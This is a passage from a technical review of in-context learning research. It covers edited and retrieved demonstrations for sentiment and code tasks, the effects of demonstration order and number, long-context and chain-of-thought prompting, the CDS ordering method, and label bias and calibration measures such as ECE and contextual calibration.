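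Their explanation, contextual evidence shift, builds on the Bayesian and kernel accounts. A model uses the prompt to infer the task, what kind of input to expect, and which features matter. Editing the demonstrations makes these assumptions fit the unedited query less well. The size of the mismatch depends on how heavily the model weights the edited demonstrations as well as how many there are. If eight of 32 demonstrations are edited and all count equally, the edited ones supply a quarter of the evidence. If the model weights each edited demonstration twice as heavily as each of the others, they supply $16/(16+24)$, or 40%.

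This account predicts that edited demonstrations help with edited queries. In sentiment, they helped 11 of the 15 models. Qwen2.5-32B, from 2024, rose from 37.3% with unedited demonstrations to 99.2% with edited ones. But Gemma-4-2B fell from 46.1% to 28.8% and Qwen3.5-2B from 39.2% to 15.8%, which the account does not predict. The weights in the account were also not measured, so it can be made to fit many results after the fact.

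Part of the loss in sentiment classification may have a simpler explanation. The edits put words such as "wonderful" next to the label "negative". If a small model associates words with labels and does not account for "can't", these demonstrations would affect it much as flipped labels do. They would not have this effect on a larger model that handles the negation correctly, because the labels match the meaning of the edited text.

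Llama-2-7B classified 93.6% of the edited queries correctly without demonstrations, but only 48.0% with 32 correct, unedited demonstrations, which a developer could have drawn from a clean pool.

### What a model takes from example code

*What Makes In-Context Examples Effective for Code Generation?* (Dongze Li, Songqiang Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed experiments on code. The experiments used 362 problems from LeetCode, a site for programming contests and practice, and 1,427 tasks that require writing a missing function in a real software repository. They tested four models from 2024: GPT-4o-mini, the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite.

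They first compared different prompt contents. For LeetCode, they retrieved five similar problems with their correct solutions. For the repository tasks, they retrieved five pieces of code from the same project, which are not strictly solved examples. The table gives the share of tasks for which the model's program passed the tests. The LeetCode results are for Python.

| Material in the prompt | Qwen2.5-32B, LeetCode | Qwen2.5-32B, repository | GPT-4o-mini, LeetCode | GPT-4o-mini, repository |
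|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 15.2% | 39.8% | 14.9% |
| Five random items | 53.6% | 16.8% | 38.4% | 16.2% |
| Five chosen by BM25 | 55.0% | 26.7% | 40.3% | 25.2% |
| Five chosen by embeddings | 52.5% | 36.8% | 40.9% | 37.6% |
| The task's own solution | 98.6% | 78.8% | 78.5% | 84.5% |

On LeetCode, solutions to similar problems gave no significant benefit with any retriever, even one that chose problems needing the same type of algorithm. The models did not copy the solutions either, since their programs were no more similar to the retrieved code with that code in the prompt than without it.

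On the repository tasks, retrieval more than doubled the success rate, because the retrieved code contained facts about the project that were otherwise unavailable to the model. In one case, Qwen2.5-32B had to write a function that returns an identifier. Without retrieval, it left out the required prefix `urn:xmpp:caps#`. The retriever found a test that showed the expected output, and the model then wrote the function correctly. In other cases, the retrieved code showed which helper functions existed.

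Li, Chen and colleagues tested whether such information caused the gain by adding it to the code that BM25 had retrieved. They supplied one of the task's tests and the names of the functions and variables in the correct solution. On 586 tasks with at least one further test, GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 19.6% to 27.7%, close to the 30.2% it reached with embeddings. This is good evidence that the information helps, but the names came from the correct solution, which a real retriever does not have. They also added the names and tests together, so the experiment does not separate their effects. On LeetCode, adding the names brought no significant gain.

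Next they altered the code itself. For LeetCode, they started from the problem's correct solution, because similar solutions had not helped. For the repository tasks, they started from the code that the best embeddings had retrieved. The table gives Qwen2.5's success rates, again with LeetCode in Python.

| Change to the example code | 7B, LeetCode | 7B, repository | 32B, LeetCode | 32B, repository |
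|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 24.7% | 98.6% | 36.8% |
| Function names become `function0`, `function1` | 82.9% | 22.8% | 96.7% | 31.2% |
| Variable names become `var0`, `var1` | 63.0% | 20.3% | 93.1% | 31.0% |
| Both kinds of name replaced | 55.5% | 17.7% | 89.2% | 26.9% |
| Variables get common but unrelated names | 60.5% | 16.1% | 85.6% | 22.8% |
| Indentation removed | 84.0% | 22.9% | 94.5% | 35.3% |
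| Code given as a bare list of tokens | 71.3% | 20.8% | 87.0% | 32.5% |
| `for` and `while` loops exchanged | 85.1% | 21.0% | 97.5% | 34.8% |
| No example code | 38.4% | 11.4% | 55.3% | 15.2% |

Removing both function and variable names lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score on LeetCode by 31 points, although the program still worked the same way. Replacing only variable names lowered scores by up to 27 points, with the largest drop in Java. Misleading names were usually worse than meaningless ones. Removing indentation had little effect, even in Python, where indentation is part of the grammar. Presenting the code as a bare list of tokens lowered scores by up to 15 points in Python, but raised DeepSeek-Coder's score from 63.5% to 79.0%. Layout therefore matters less than names for most of these models.

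Li, Chen and colleagues conclude that names help because they carry meaning. The LeetCode results support this. When another model replaced the variable names with short descriptive ones, Qwen2.5-7B solved 86.2% of the problems, almost exactly as many as with the original names.

The repository results fit less well. Qwen2.5-32B solved 27.1% of the tasks with short descriptive names and 31.0% with `var0` and `var1`, and the other three models also did worse with the short descriptive names. Longer descriptive names did about as well as the meaningless ones. A repository task may require the project's actual names. A plausible invented name is less obviously a placeholder than `var0`, so it may lead the model to use something that doesn't exist.

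### Consequences for lexical and syntactic scores

Renaming variables separates lexical from syntactic similarity, as these two lines show:

```
total = price * count
var0 = var1 * var2
```

Their syntax trees have the same shape, so their syntactic similarity is 1. They share only two of eight distinct tokens, so their Jaccard index is 0.25. If the first line is the query, SCCLLM's formula gives the second a score of 0.7 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 1, or 0.48. An exact copy would score 1, and the difference comes entirely from the lexical part. A retriever that compared only tree shapes could not distinguish an example with helpful names from one whose names had lowered the model's performance by 31 points.

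Exchanging `for` and `while` loops, by contrast, changes the syntax tree but keeps most of the tokens. In Python, this lowered the four models' scores on LeetCode by 1 to 9 points, compared with 6 to 23 for replacing variable names. These results support giving lexical similarity more weight than syntactic similarity, as SCCLLM does, but they do not support any exact ratio.

Experiments that alter the demonstrations concern how a model reads an example, not how a retriever should find one. DAIL-SQL chose better demonstrations after it masked table and column names for the ranking. A retriever can ignore names when it compares structures and still leave them in the prompt for the model. A high lexical score also doesn't guarantee useful names, since the shared names may be as vague as `data` or `result`.

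Li, Chen and colleagues tested only code writing. Names could even distract a model that is looking for faults, because a vulnerable function and its patched version usually share them.

### Edited demonstrations and real ones

An edited demonstration may be unlike anything a retriever would return. Few pools contain code with every variable named `var0`, and a search for film reviews would seldom return 32 sentences with the same kind of negation. Such extreme prompts caused the largest losses in these experiments. When only a quarter of the sentiment demonstrations were edited, even Llama-2-7B lost just 1.5 points.

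An edit also rarely changes just one property. Reversing a review changes both its wording and its label, and turning code into a list of tokens makes it longer as well as harder to read. The LeetCode experiments are further limited because they altered the correct answer to the problem and measured how well a model could still use it, whereas a retrieved neighbour solves a different problem.

Some of these altered demonstrations resemble data found in practice. A pool built from vulnerable functions and their patches contains many near-identical items with opposite labels, much like the reversed reviews. Minified code, which programmers compress by shortening its names, resembles the code with meaningless variables. Attackers could also alter demonstrations deliberately, which research from 2024 showed can mislead code models. Developers could estimate the practical risk by counting how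 often their retriever returns such items and measuring accuracy on those queries separately.

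## Experiments that vary order and number

A language model processes its demonstrations in sequence, so reordering them changes the prompt. Researchers measure the effect of order by rearranging a fixed set of demonstrations, and the effect of number by adding demonstrations under a fixed selection rule. Adding demonstrations also lengthens the prompt and, if a retriever supplies them, brings in ones less similar to the input.

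### Reordering the same demonstrations

In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tested all 24 orders of four film-review demonstrations, two positive and two negative, on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models with 0.1 to 175 billion parameters. Some orders gave an accuracy above 85%, and others about 50%, which is chance. The largest GPT-3 model's accuracy varied little across runs on film reviews (standard deviation 0.6 points), but more when it judged whether sentences were subjective (7.3 points).

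An order that worked well for one model could work badly for another. The same order gave 88.7% with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and 51.6% with the next smaller version. Across the 24 orders, the rank correlation between GPT-3's 2.7-billion and 175-billion versions was only 0.05. No pattern of labels, such as alternating positive and negative, worked well for every model. *Order Matters* (2025), which compares the effects of reordering demonstrations and choosing different ones, also reports that universally good orders are hard to find. A developer who switches models therefore has to tune the order again.

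Most of the bad orders failed in the same way, by making the model give nearly every query the same label. Lu and colleagues used this to choose an order without any further labelled data:

1. The model reads the demonstrations in each candidate order and writes new inputs in the same style. These inputs, without labels, form a test set.
2. For each order, the model classifies the whole test set, and $p_v$ is the share of inputs that get label $v$.
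3. The method prefers the orders with the highest entropy, $-\sum_v p_v\ln p_v$.

With two labels, if an order makes the model answer "positive" 95% of the time, the predicted labels have an entropy of 0.20, compared with 0.69 for an even split. Choosing orders with high entropy raised the accuracy of the 0.8-billion-parameter GPT-2 on film reviews from 74.5% to 84.8%. The average relative improvement across eleven classification tasks was 13%. The method suits tasks where the labels are about equally common. In fault detection, where most functions are safe, it could favour an order that makes the model flag half of them.

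### Ordering by similarity

Demonstrations can be ordered by the retriever's similarity scores, with the most similar one either last, next to the query, or first. They can also be ordered from easy to hard. Putting the most similar demonstration last is common because many models give extra weight to the end of the prompt. In the bounds-check example, this would put the safe candidate, whose label is wrong for the query, where it may have the most influence.

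Gao and colleagues tested both similarity rules on code, with Codex and four demonstrations. The table gives BLEU scores for comments and the share of exact matches for the other two tasks. Each row for random order is an average over three orders.

| Selection | Order | Comments | Bug fixing, short functions | Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | 20.5 | 9.5% | 15.5% |
| Random | Most similar last | 21.0 | 9.9% | 16.0% |
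| Random | Most similar first | 19.8 | 9.0% | 15.2% |
| BM25 | Random | 22.4 | 30.5% | 18.5% |
| BM25 | Most similar last | 22.2 | 31.0% | 17.6% |
| BM25 | Most similar first | 22.1 | 29.8% | 18.2% |

Putting the most similar demonstration last was best, or tied for best, in 17 of 27 comparisons, which also cover a third selection method and several more measures. If the three orders were equally good, each would be best in about nine. But the comparisons are far from independent, because several score the same outputs with different measures. The differences are also small. With BM25, the best order for bug fixing beat the worst by about one percentage point, whereas replacing random demonstrations with ones chosen by BM25 added about 20 points.

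Order usually mattered less with retrieved demonstrations than with a fixed random set. When Codex repaired longer functions, the standard deviation across three orders was about 0.4 points with BM25 and 1.2 with the random set. One likely reason is that retrieved demonstrations resemble one another, so swapping two of them changes the prompt less. On the Python task, however, demonstrations retrieved with the encoder UniXcoder gave a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, compared with 0.3 for the random set, although both equal only a few answers out of 500.

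Given these results, putting the most similar example last is a reasonable default for a developer who retrieves a few pieces of code, though the order makes little difference. The results don't cover fault detection, where the answer is a single label that the model could copy from the last demonstration.

### From a few demonstrations to thousands

Gao and colleagues also varied the number of demonstrations from 1 to 64, selecting them with BM25 and placing the most similar last. Scores rose at first on all three tasks. For bug fixing, they peaked at 32 demonstrations and fell sharply at 64, because the demonstrations exceeded Codex's prompt length limit. At 64, more than 80% of the examples were truncated, losing 44% of their characters. The Python examples were short enough to fit, and scores levelled off after 32. Gao and colleagues recommend using four demonstrations, which achieved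 95% to 98% of the best score on each task.

Later models accept far longer prompts. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) tested up to about 2,000 demonstrations on models of about 7 billion parameters, including versions of Llama 2 adapted to long prompts. The five classification tasks had between 6 and 151 labels. Going from 10 to 1,000 randomly chosen demonstrations raised the accuracy of one Llama 2 version by an average of 36.8 points.

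Retrieval mattered much less in these long prompts. On Banking-77, which sorts bank customers' questions into 77 categories, BM25 beat random choice by 51.5 points with one demonstration and by 4.9 points with 1,500. Much of this drop follows from the number of demonstrations. A single random demonstration will seldom show the right category, but 1,500 include about 19 for each. They also make up 15% of the pool, so the chance that they include at least one of a query's ten nearest neighbours is $1-0.85^{10}$, or about 80%.

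With a long prompt, the model may select the relevant demonstrations itself, as a retriever would. Bertsch and colleagues changed the model's attention so that each demonstration could draw only on others near it in the prompt, while the query could still draw on all of them, and accuracy stayed nearly the same. This suggests that the model mainly picks out relevant demonstrations when it answers and gains little from relating distant demonstrations to one another. A long prompt would not necessarily prevent the errors that near-identical code causes, since the model could still pick out a patched version of the query and copy its label.

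Order also mattered less with more demonstrations. Shuffling 1,000 of them changed less than half as many answers as shuffling ten. But grouping the demonstrations by label lowered the accuracy of a Llama 2 version by 25.7 points on a task with 151 labels and 1,169 demonstrations. Grouping had little effect with few demonstrations because most labels occurred only once or twice. A developer who fills a long prompt from a pool sorted by label should therefore shuffle the demonstrations first.

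In *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models*, Baek, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested more kinds of task, using 18 data sets that cover translation, summarising, reasoning and classification. They used three models from 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. With 64 demonstrations, choosing by embedding similarity significantly beat random choice in 5 of 54 comparisons, and choosing a varied set did so in 7. Chance alone would produce one or two. Selection made a small difference at most with this many demonstrations, although the translation and summarising tests used only three runs each and could easily have missed a modest one. Choosing by similarity still helped when there were few demonstrations.

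Baek and colleagues also found no clear effect of order at 64 demonstrations:

| Order | Summarising | Translation | Reasoning | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 31.0 | 55.3 | 65.0 | 53.9 |
| Most similar first | 30.7 | 55.7 | 64.1 | 53.4 |
| Most similar last | 30.9 | 55.2 | 64.8 | 53.9 |

A fixed random set of demonstrations takes less compute than a set retrieved for each query, which is an advantage if the two work equally well. The model can process the fixed set once and reuse the stored result, but it has to process each new retrieved set from scratch. For $n$ tokens of demonstrations and $k$ tokens of query, the compute per query grows with $kn$ for the fixed set and $n^2$ for a retrieved one. With 10,000 demonstration tokens and 100 query tokens, the fixed set takes about a hundredth of the compute.

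Neither group tested code. Functions are much longer than bank customers' questions, so fewer fit in a prompt, and a random sample is less likely to include a close match to the test input.

### Demonstrations with worked reasoning

A demonstration can also include the steps that lead to its answer, known as a chain of thought. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the results for long prompts hold for such demonstrations, using up to 128 of them on mathematics problems and questions about detective novels. The study compared ordinary models, such as Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-14B from 2024, with reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. The reasoning models included Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-R1, all from 2025.

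On classification, non-reasoning models improved steadily with more demonstrations. On the reasoning tasks, their scores were unstable and often fell, even for the 70-billion-parameter Llama, while reasoning models generally improved. Qwen3-14B's accuracy on geometry rose from 66.2% with 16 demonstrations to 73.1% with 128, and the reasoning it generated became 24% shorter. The whole accuracy gain came after 64 demonstrations, when accuracy was still 65.1%. With its reasoning mode off, the model scored 65.8% with 128 demonstrations.

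Chung and colleagues conclude that the reasoning models learn procedures from the demonstrations. To test this, they kept every question and answer but replaced every worked solution with the one from the first demonstration.

| Model and worked solutions | 16 demonstrations | 128 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, matching | 57.6% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, all the same | 57.6% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3-14B, matching | 66.2% | 73.1% |
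| Qwen3-14B, all the same | 67.0% | 70.6% |

The matching solutions helped by 1.3 and 2.5 points at 128 demonstrations, which gives their view some support. But Qwen3-8B gained over eight points from the extra demonstrations even when nearly all the solutions belonged to a different problem. Most of its improvement must therefore have come from something other than matching solutions, such as the questions, the answers or the length of the prompt.

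For each query, Chung and colleagues ranked the training questions by embedding similarity and compared the most similar with the least similar as demonstrations. The most similar questions did better on Banking-77. But in geometry, number theory and the detective questions, they did worse than both the least similar questions and a set chosen without regard to similarity.

One of their examples shows how this can happen. The query describes a right-angled triangle with short sides of 60 and 80. A line from the right angle meets the longest side at 90 degrees and divides it into two parts, and the model has to find the length of one of them. The retrieved demonstration is also about right-angled triangles in a diagram, but its triangles have angles of 60 degrees, so its solution just halves a side twice, a method that is useless for the query.

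The comparison may have exaggerated the result because the two prompts differed in order as well as content. The most similar questions came in descending order of similarity and the least similar in ascending order. The size of the ordering effect is unknown.

Chung and colleagues also report that order matters more as the number of worked demonstrations grows, the opposite of the pattern in classification. They repeated the test with new demonstrations in five random orders. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy in percentage points. The last column is for 128 demonstrations in number theory and 90 in geometry.

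| Model and task | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 or 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, number theory | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, number theory | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, geometry | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, geometry | 3.6 | 8.1 | 6.4 | 6.3 |

Only Qwen2.5-14B shows a steady rise. A standard deviation from five values is typically off by about a third, so most of the other changes could be noise. The evidence better supports the weaker claim that sensitivity to order does not reliably fade on these tasks as it does in classification. Even this claim conflicts with the reasoning column in Baek and colleagues' results, but they used multiple-choice questions and compared averages under three rules, which could hide differences between individual orders.

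Who wrote the solutions also mattered. Llama-3.1-8B scored 23.6% with 16 geometry demonstrations from the data set, but 35.6% with solutions it had written itself, even though all of those reached a wrong answer. Chung and colleagues suggest that a model learns more easily from reasoning in its own style. Solutions by a stronger model gave mixed results. In number theory, Qwen3-8B did better with 16 solutions by Qwen3-14B than with 16 of its own (86.3% versus 83.6%), but worse with 128 (81.2% versus 88.5%).

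### Arranging demonstrations in a smooth sequence

Chung and colleagues' ordering method, Curvilinear Demonstration Selection or CDS, arranges demonstrations so that each leads gradually to the next, as in a textbook. Despite its name, it does not select any. It treats the embeddings $e_1, e_2, \ldots$ of the ordered demonstrations, including their solutions, as points on a path and measures how sharply the path turns at each one:

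$$\theta_i=\arccos\frac{(e_i-e_{i-1})\cdot(e_{i+1}-e_i)}{\lVert e_i-e_{i-1}\rVert\,\lVert e_{i+1}-e_i\rVert}$$

The sum of these angles is the total curvature. For three demonstrations at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the order 0, 1, 2 has a curvature of 0. The order 0, 2, 1 doubles back, so its curvature is $\pi$ (180 degrees). Among random orders of 128 demonstrations, lower curvature tended to go with higher accuracy, with a correlation of −0.55.

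Finding the smoothest order by trying them all is impossible, since even 16 demonstrations have about 21 trillion orders. CDS therefore uses an approximation based on the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest route through a set of cities:

1. It assigns a cost to placing demonstration $j$ directly after $i$. One part of the cost is the distance between their embeddings. The other is an angle that is largest when another demonstration lies between the two, which discourages skipping over it.
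2. It builds a round trip by repeatedly moving to the cheapest next demonstration.
3. It reverses sections of the trip wherever this lowers the total cost.
4. It cuts the trip at its most expensive link to get a sequence, and keeps the smoothest result from up to ten starting points.

This takes less than a minute for 128 demonstrations on an ordinary processor and doesn't require running the language model. The table shows accuracy on geometry for Qwen3-14B and for GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from late 2025. BGE-M3 is an alternative encoder.

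| Model and order | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, original order | 76.0% | 74.7% | 75.4% | 75.8% |
| GPT-5.2, CDS | 81.2% | 78.1% | 80.8% | 76.0% |
| GPT-5.2, CDS with BGE-M3 | 80.4% | 78.3% | 76.8% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, original order | 66.2% | 65.8% | 65.1% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, CDS | 65.6% | 68.3% | 68.9% | 73.9% |
| Qwen3-14B, CDS with BGE-M3 | 66.6% | 67.9% | 70.4% | 74.3% |

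The largest gain, 5.42 points (26 of 479 questions), is for GPT-5.2 with 64 demonstrations. With BGE-M3 in the same setting, the gain is only 1.5 points. Over all 24 combinations of task, model and number of demonstrations in the main comparison, CDS with the first encoder gained an average of 1.6 points and did worse than the original order in five. The 5.42-point gain is the best of many results, so it probably overstates what a developer should expect, for the reason Li and Long give for tuned prompts.

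A second test gives better evidence that smoothness itself matters. Chung and colleagues arranged the same demonstrations in an order that also kept similar ones close together but favoured sharp turns. CDS beat this order in all 16 comparisons, by 0.2 to 7.7 points. However, the test compares CDS with a deliberately bad order, not with the random order developers would otherwise use.

GPT-5.2 does not fit the claim that reasoning models benefit from more demonstrations. As the number of demonstrations rose from 16 to 128, its geometry score stayed about the same in the original order and fell by five points under CDS. The table has no results for fewer than 16 demonstrations, so it doesn't show whether the model needed any.

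### Whether strong models need demonstrations

Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, argue that strong models don't need demonstrations for mathematics. They tested mostly 2024 models, including Qwen2.5 (up to 72 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (up to 70 billion), on school-level word problems (GSM8K) and competition problems (MATH). Every prompt, with or without demonstrations, included an instruction to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box.

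Cheng and colleagues first found that common test software for GSM8K wrongly took the last number in a response as the answer. If a model boxed the answer 18 and then added "over 7 days", the software would read 7. Models given demonstrations seldom had this problem because they copied an ending such as "So the answer is 18". Once they corrected the scoring, prompts without demonstrations did best. The demonstrations had mostly taught the models to answer in a format the software could score correctly.

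With corrected scoring, eight demonstrations usually gave the same results as none or worse, whether they were chosen at random, by similarity or by one of five more elaborate methods. Demonstrations with solutions by the stronger models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max worked better than the usual ones but seldom beat having no demonstrations. For Qwen2.5-72B, replacing half of the demonstrations' tokens with "XXX" did little harm, so the model apparently used little of their content. Weaker and older models, such as Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B, gained from demonstrations, which may explain why earlier research found them so useful.

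Demonstrations may even lower accuracy when the instructions are already complete. In *Absurd World*, Albright, Muktadir and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models a commentary on a penalty shoot-out with altered rules, such as a point for every miss, and asked who had won. The prompt stated the rules in full. Average accuracy was 94.6% without demonstrations and 81.8% with three.

The comparison is unfair because the questions with demonstrations came from the harder half of the original set. But if every model saw the same questions, the harder half must have averaged at least 89.2%, since the easier half could not have averaged more than 100%. The choice of questions would then account for at most 5.4 points of the 12.8-point drop.

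The argument against demonstrations rests on tasks that models already know or that the prompt fully explains. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) tested a task that exists only in the prompt. Each place on a hidden grid holds a fruit. The model first reads a list of 48 to 80 fruits visited on a random walk between neighbouring places, and could work out the grid from this list. It then sees pairs such as "lime, cucumber", in which the second fruit is two steps to the right of the first, and has to complete a new pair. The prompt never mentions a grid or a direction.

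Each demonstration was a complete case of this kind with the fruits in different places, so the model could not copy the answer. Three closed models from 2026, GPT-6.1-Terra, Gemini-3.8-Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus, improved substantially with demonstrations. GPT-6.1-Terra reached over 80% with 32 demonstrations.

Some of the gain came from a shortcut. On the 4-by-4 grids, the pairs in the query rule out 13 of the 16 fruits, and a model could learn from the demonstrations to guess among the other three. Guessing this way would give 33% accuracy, far below GPT-6.1-Terra's score. Shuffling the query's walk, which destroys the information about the grid, also clearly lowered the closed models' accuracy. These models must therefore have used the grid as well.

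This result limits Cheng and colleagues' conclusion without contradicting it. Matsutani and colleagues switched reasoning off, or set it to low for Gemini, and allowed only 16 tokens for the answer. A model allowed to reason might work out the grid without help. Their "zero-shot" prompts also contained three to ten pairs, which most researchers would count as demonstrations. Together, the two experiments suggest that a strong model gains from demonstrations when they supply something it can't get from its training or the instructions. The code-writing experiments fit this, since retrieved code helped only with tasks that depended on a particular project.

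Current practice reflects the same difference. In its technical report on *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), Yandex tests base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, with five demonstrations on most tasks, one on code, and none on extended reasoning. One of these models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, solved 38.1% of a set of programming problems after one demonstration, but scored close to zero on the extended-reasoning tests.

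## Measurements of label bias and confidence

A developer who runs a fault detector on a thousand functions can't check every answer, so even if 80% of them are right, the developer needs to know which ones to trust. The probability that a model assigns to its own output can be a very poor guide. In *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code*, Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 fill in missing lines in Python projects. Among completions with an average probability above 90% per token, only 52% passed the projects' tests.

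### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts $n$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence, $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$, with the share of its answers that are right, $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here is an invented example with 100 answers and three bins.

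| Average confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 50 | 30 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.80 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 13 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.06 |

Even with an ECE of 0.09, a developer who accepted only the answers in the highest-confidence bin would get seven wrong answers out of 20.

ECE can also be low for a useless measure of confidence. The model in the example is right 64 times out of 100, so if it gave every answer a confidence of 0.64, its ECE would be 0, but the confidence would not help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. Spiess and colleagues therefore also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). They convert it into a skill score, which is positive if the confidences do better than a constant confidence equal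 to the model's accuracy, and 1 if they are perfect. If every answer in a bin has the bin's average confidence, the skill score in the example is −0.08, so a constant 0.64 would have been slightly better.

### Bias towards labels in the prompt

Some misplaced confidence comes from the labels in the prompt. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) tested GPT-3 with randomly drawn demonstrations and found a majority-label bias, which favours the most frequent answer in the prompt, and a recency bias, which favours answers near the end. The last label outweighed the other three in one test, where the 2.7-billion-parameter version classified film reviews as negative nearly 90% of the time after three positive demonstrations followed by a negative one. On factual questions, half of the model's answers repeated one of the four answers in the prompt, about twice as often as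 one of those answers was correct.

These biases mostly shift the model's scores towards one label and leave the ranking of the queries intact. With one prompt, GPT-3 classified far too many reviews as positive, but raising the probability threshold for "positive" from 50% to 68% would have made it 94% accurate.

Contextual calibration estimates this shift without any labelled data. The model reads the same demonstrations followed by an input with no content, such as "N/A", and its answer to that input shows which way the prompt leans. The method then divides the lean out:

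$$\hat y=\arg\max_y \frac{p(y\mid D,x)}{p(y\mid D,x_0)}$$

where $D$ is the set of demonstrations, $x$ the query and $x_0$ the empty input. For a prompt with one negative and one positive review, GPT-3 rated "N/A" as 61.8% positive. Suppose it then rates a real review as 58% positive. The corrected scores are 0.58/0.618, or 0.94, for "positive" and 0.42/0.382, or 1.10, for "negative", so the answer changes to "negative".

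With four demonstrations, the correction raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy on news topics from 61.0% to 85.9%. On film reviews, where that model already scored 93.6%, the gain was less than one percentage point. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues point out that their "calibration" differs from the statistical kind. They adjusted the scores to get more answers right, and did not test whether answers given 80% probability were right 80% of the time.

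Similarity retrieval could strengthen the majority-label bias. If functions that look alike tend to have the same label, the nearest neighbours of a query may all be labelled "safe", and Ming Liu's experiments showed that models have difficulty giving an answer that no demonstration has. This risk is an inference from results on random and constructed prompts, since neither study counted how often a retriever returns a set with only one label.

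Dividing out a prompt's lean toward certain labels may also discard useful evidence. When a retriever picks demonstrations for each query, their labels carry information about that query, which is one reason retrieval works. *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* (2023) helps to show when the correction is justified. By Bayes' rule, $p(y\mid x)\propto p(x\mid y)\,p(y)$, and the paper argues that language models mostly estimate $p(x\mid y)$ correctly but $p(y)$ incorrectly. It estimates the faulty $p(y)$ from inputs that the model generates, and reports gains of up to 27 points in F1 averaged over labels. Removing the lean loses nothing when all queries share one prompt, because the lean then carries no information about any particular query, but this does not hold for retrieved neighbours.

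### A correction for each query

Contextual calibration also becomes expensive with retrieval, because every query has a different prompt and needs its own runs with empty inputs. Tan, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning*, avoid the extra runs by using probabilities that the model computes anyway while it reads the demonstrations. Just before it reaches the label $y_j$ of demonstration $j$, it has a prediction for that label, based on the input $e_j$ and the earlier demonstrations $D_{j-1}$. The surprise is

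$$-\log p(y_j\mid e_j,D_{j-1})$$

A demonstration labelled "faulty" has a surprise of 0.11 if the model gave that label a probability of 90%, and 2.30 if the model gave it 10%. On four tasks with two labels each, a more surprising demonstration moved the model's later answers further towards its label.

The method works as follows:

1. For each demonstration, it records the log probability of every possible label, with a sign that marks whether the label was the right one.
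2. A small recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time, turns these records into an adjustment $a_y$ for each label.
3. The method adds $a_y$ to the log probability of label $y$ for the query and picks the highest total.

Suppose the model gives a function a 60% probability of being safe and a 40% probability of being faulty, and the adjustment for "safe" is −0.5. This multiplies 0.60 by e^−0.5, or about 0.61, which gives 0.36. That is less than 0.40, so the answer becomes "faulty". The network learns its adjustments from labelled examples, which contextual calibration doesn't need.

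Tan and colleagues tested this on eight data sets of ordinary text, using three demonstrations chosen by BM25. The table gives average accuracy for two Qwen models from 2024.

| Correction | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.1% | 77.4% |
| Contextual calibration, per query | 72.8% | 78.2% |
| Learned, the same for all queries | 76.8% | 79.6% |
| Surprise Calibration | 78.7% | 81.0% |

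Surprise Calibration gained 4.6 and 3.5 points over no correction, but a learned correction that ignores the individual prompt achieved more than half of that improvement. The larger model gained 14 points on one test of whether a sentence follows from another, but less than half a point on three of the other data sets. With one or two demonstrations, Surprise Calibration lowered the smaller model's accuracy on film reviews by about two points.

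For the smaller model, contextual calibration did worse on average than no correction, and it lowered the score on spam detection by nearly eight points. This would fit the concern that calibration removes useful evidence along with the bias, but the experiment did not test this.

Tan and colleagues also found an anti-recency bias, in which a model is less likely to predict the label it has just read. This bias, the opposite of GPT-3's, weakened as the number of demonstrations grew from three to 20. Developers therefore have to check in the model they are using whether the last demonstration makes its own label more or less likely.

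### How demonstrations change calibration

Surprise Calibration, like the earlier contextual calibration, was evaluated on accuracy. In *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured ECE, mainly on LLaMA models from 2023 with 7 to 30 billion parameters. They drew demonstrations from the training set without regard to similarity. The table gives accuracy, then ECE, for the largest model.

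| Task | No demonstrations | 1 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 0.37 / 0.261 | 0.83 / 0.043 | 0.82 / 0.049 | 0.86 / 0.047 |
| Film reviews | 0.61 / 0.083 | 0.93 / 0.163 | 0.96 / 0.112 | 0.96 / 0.080 |
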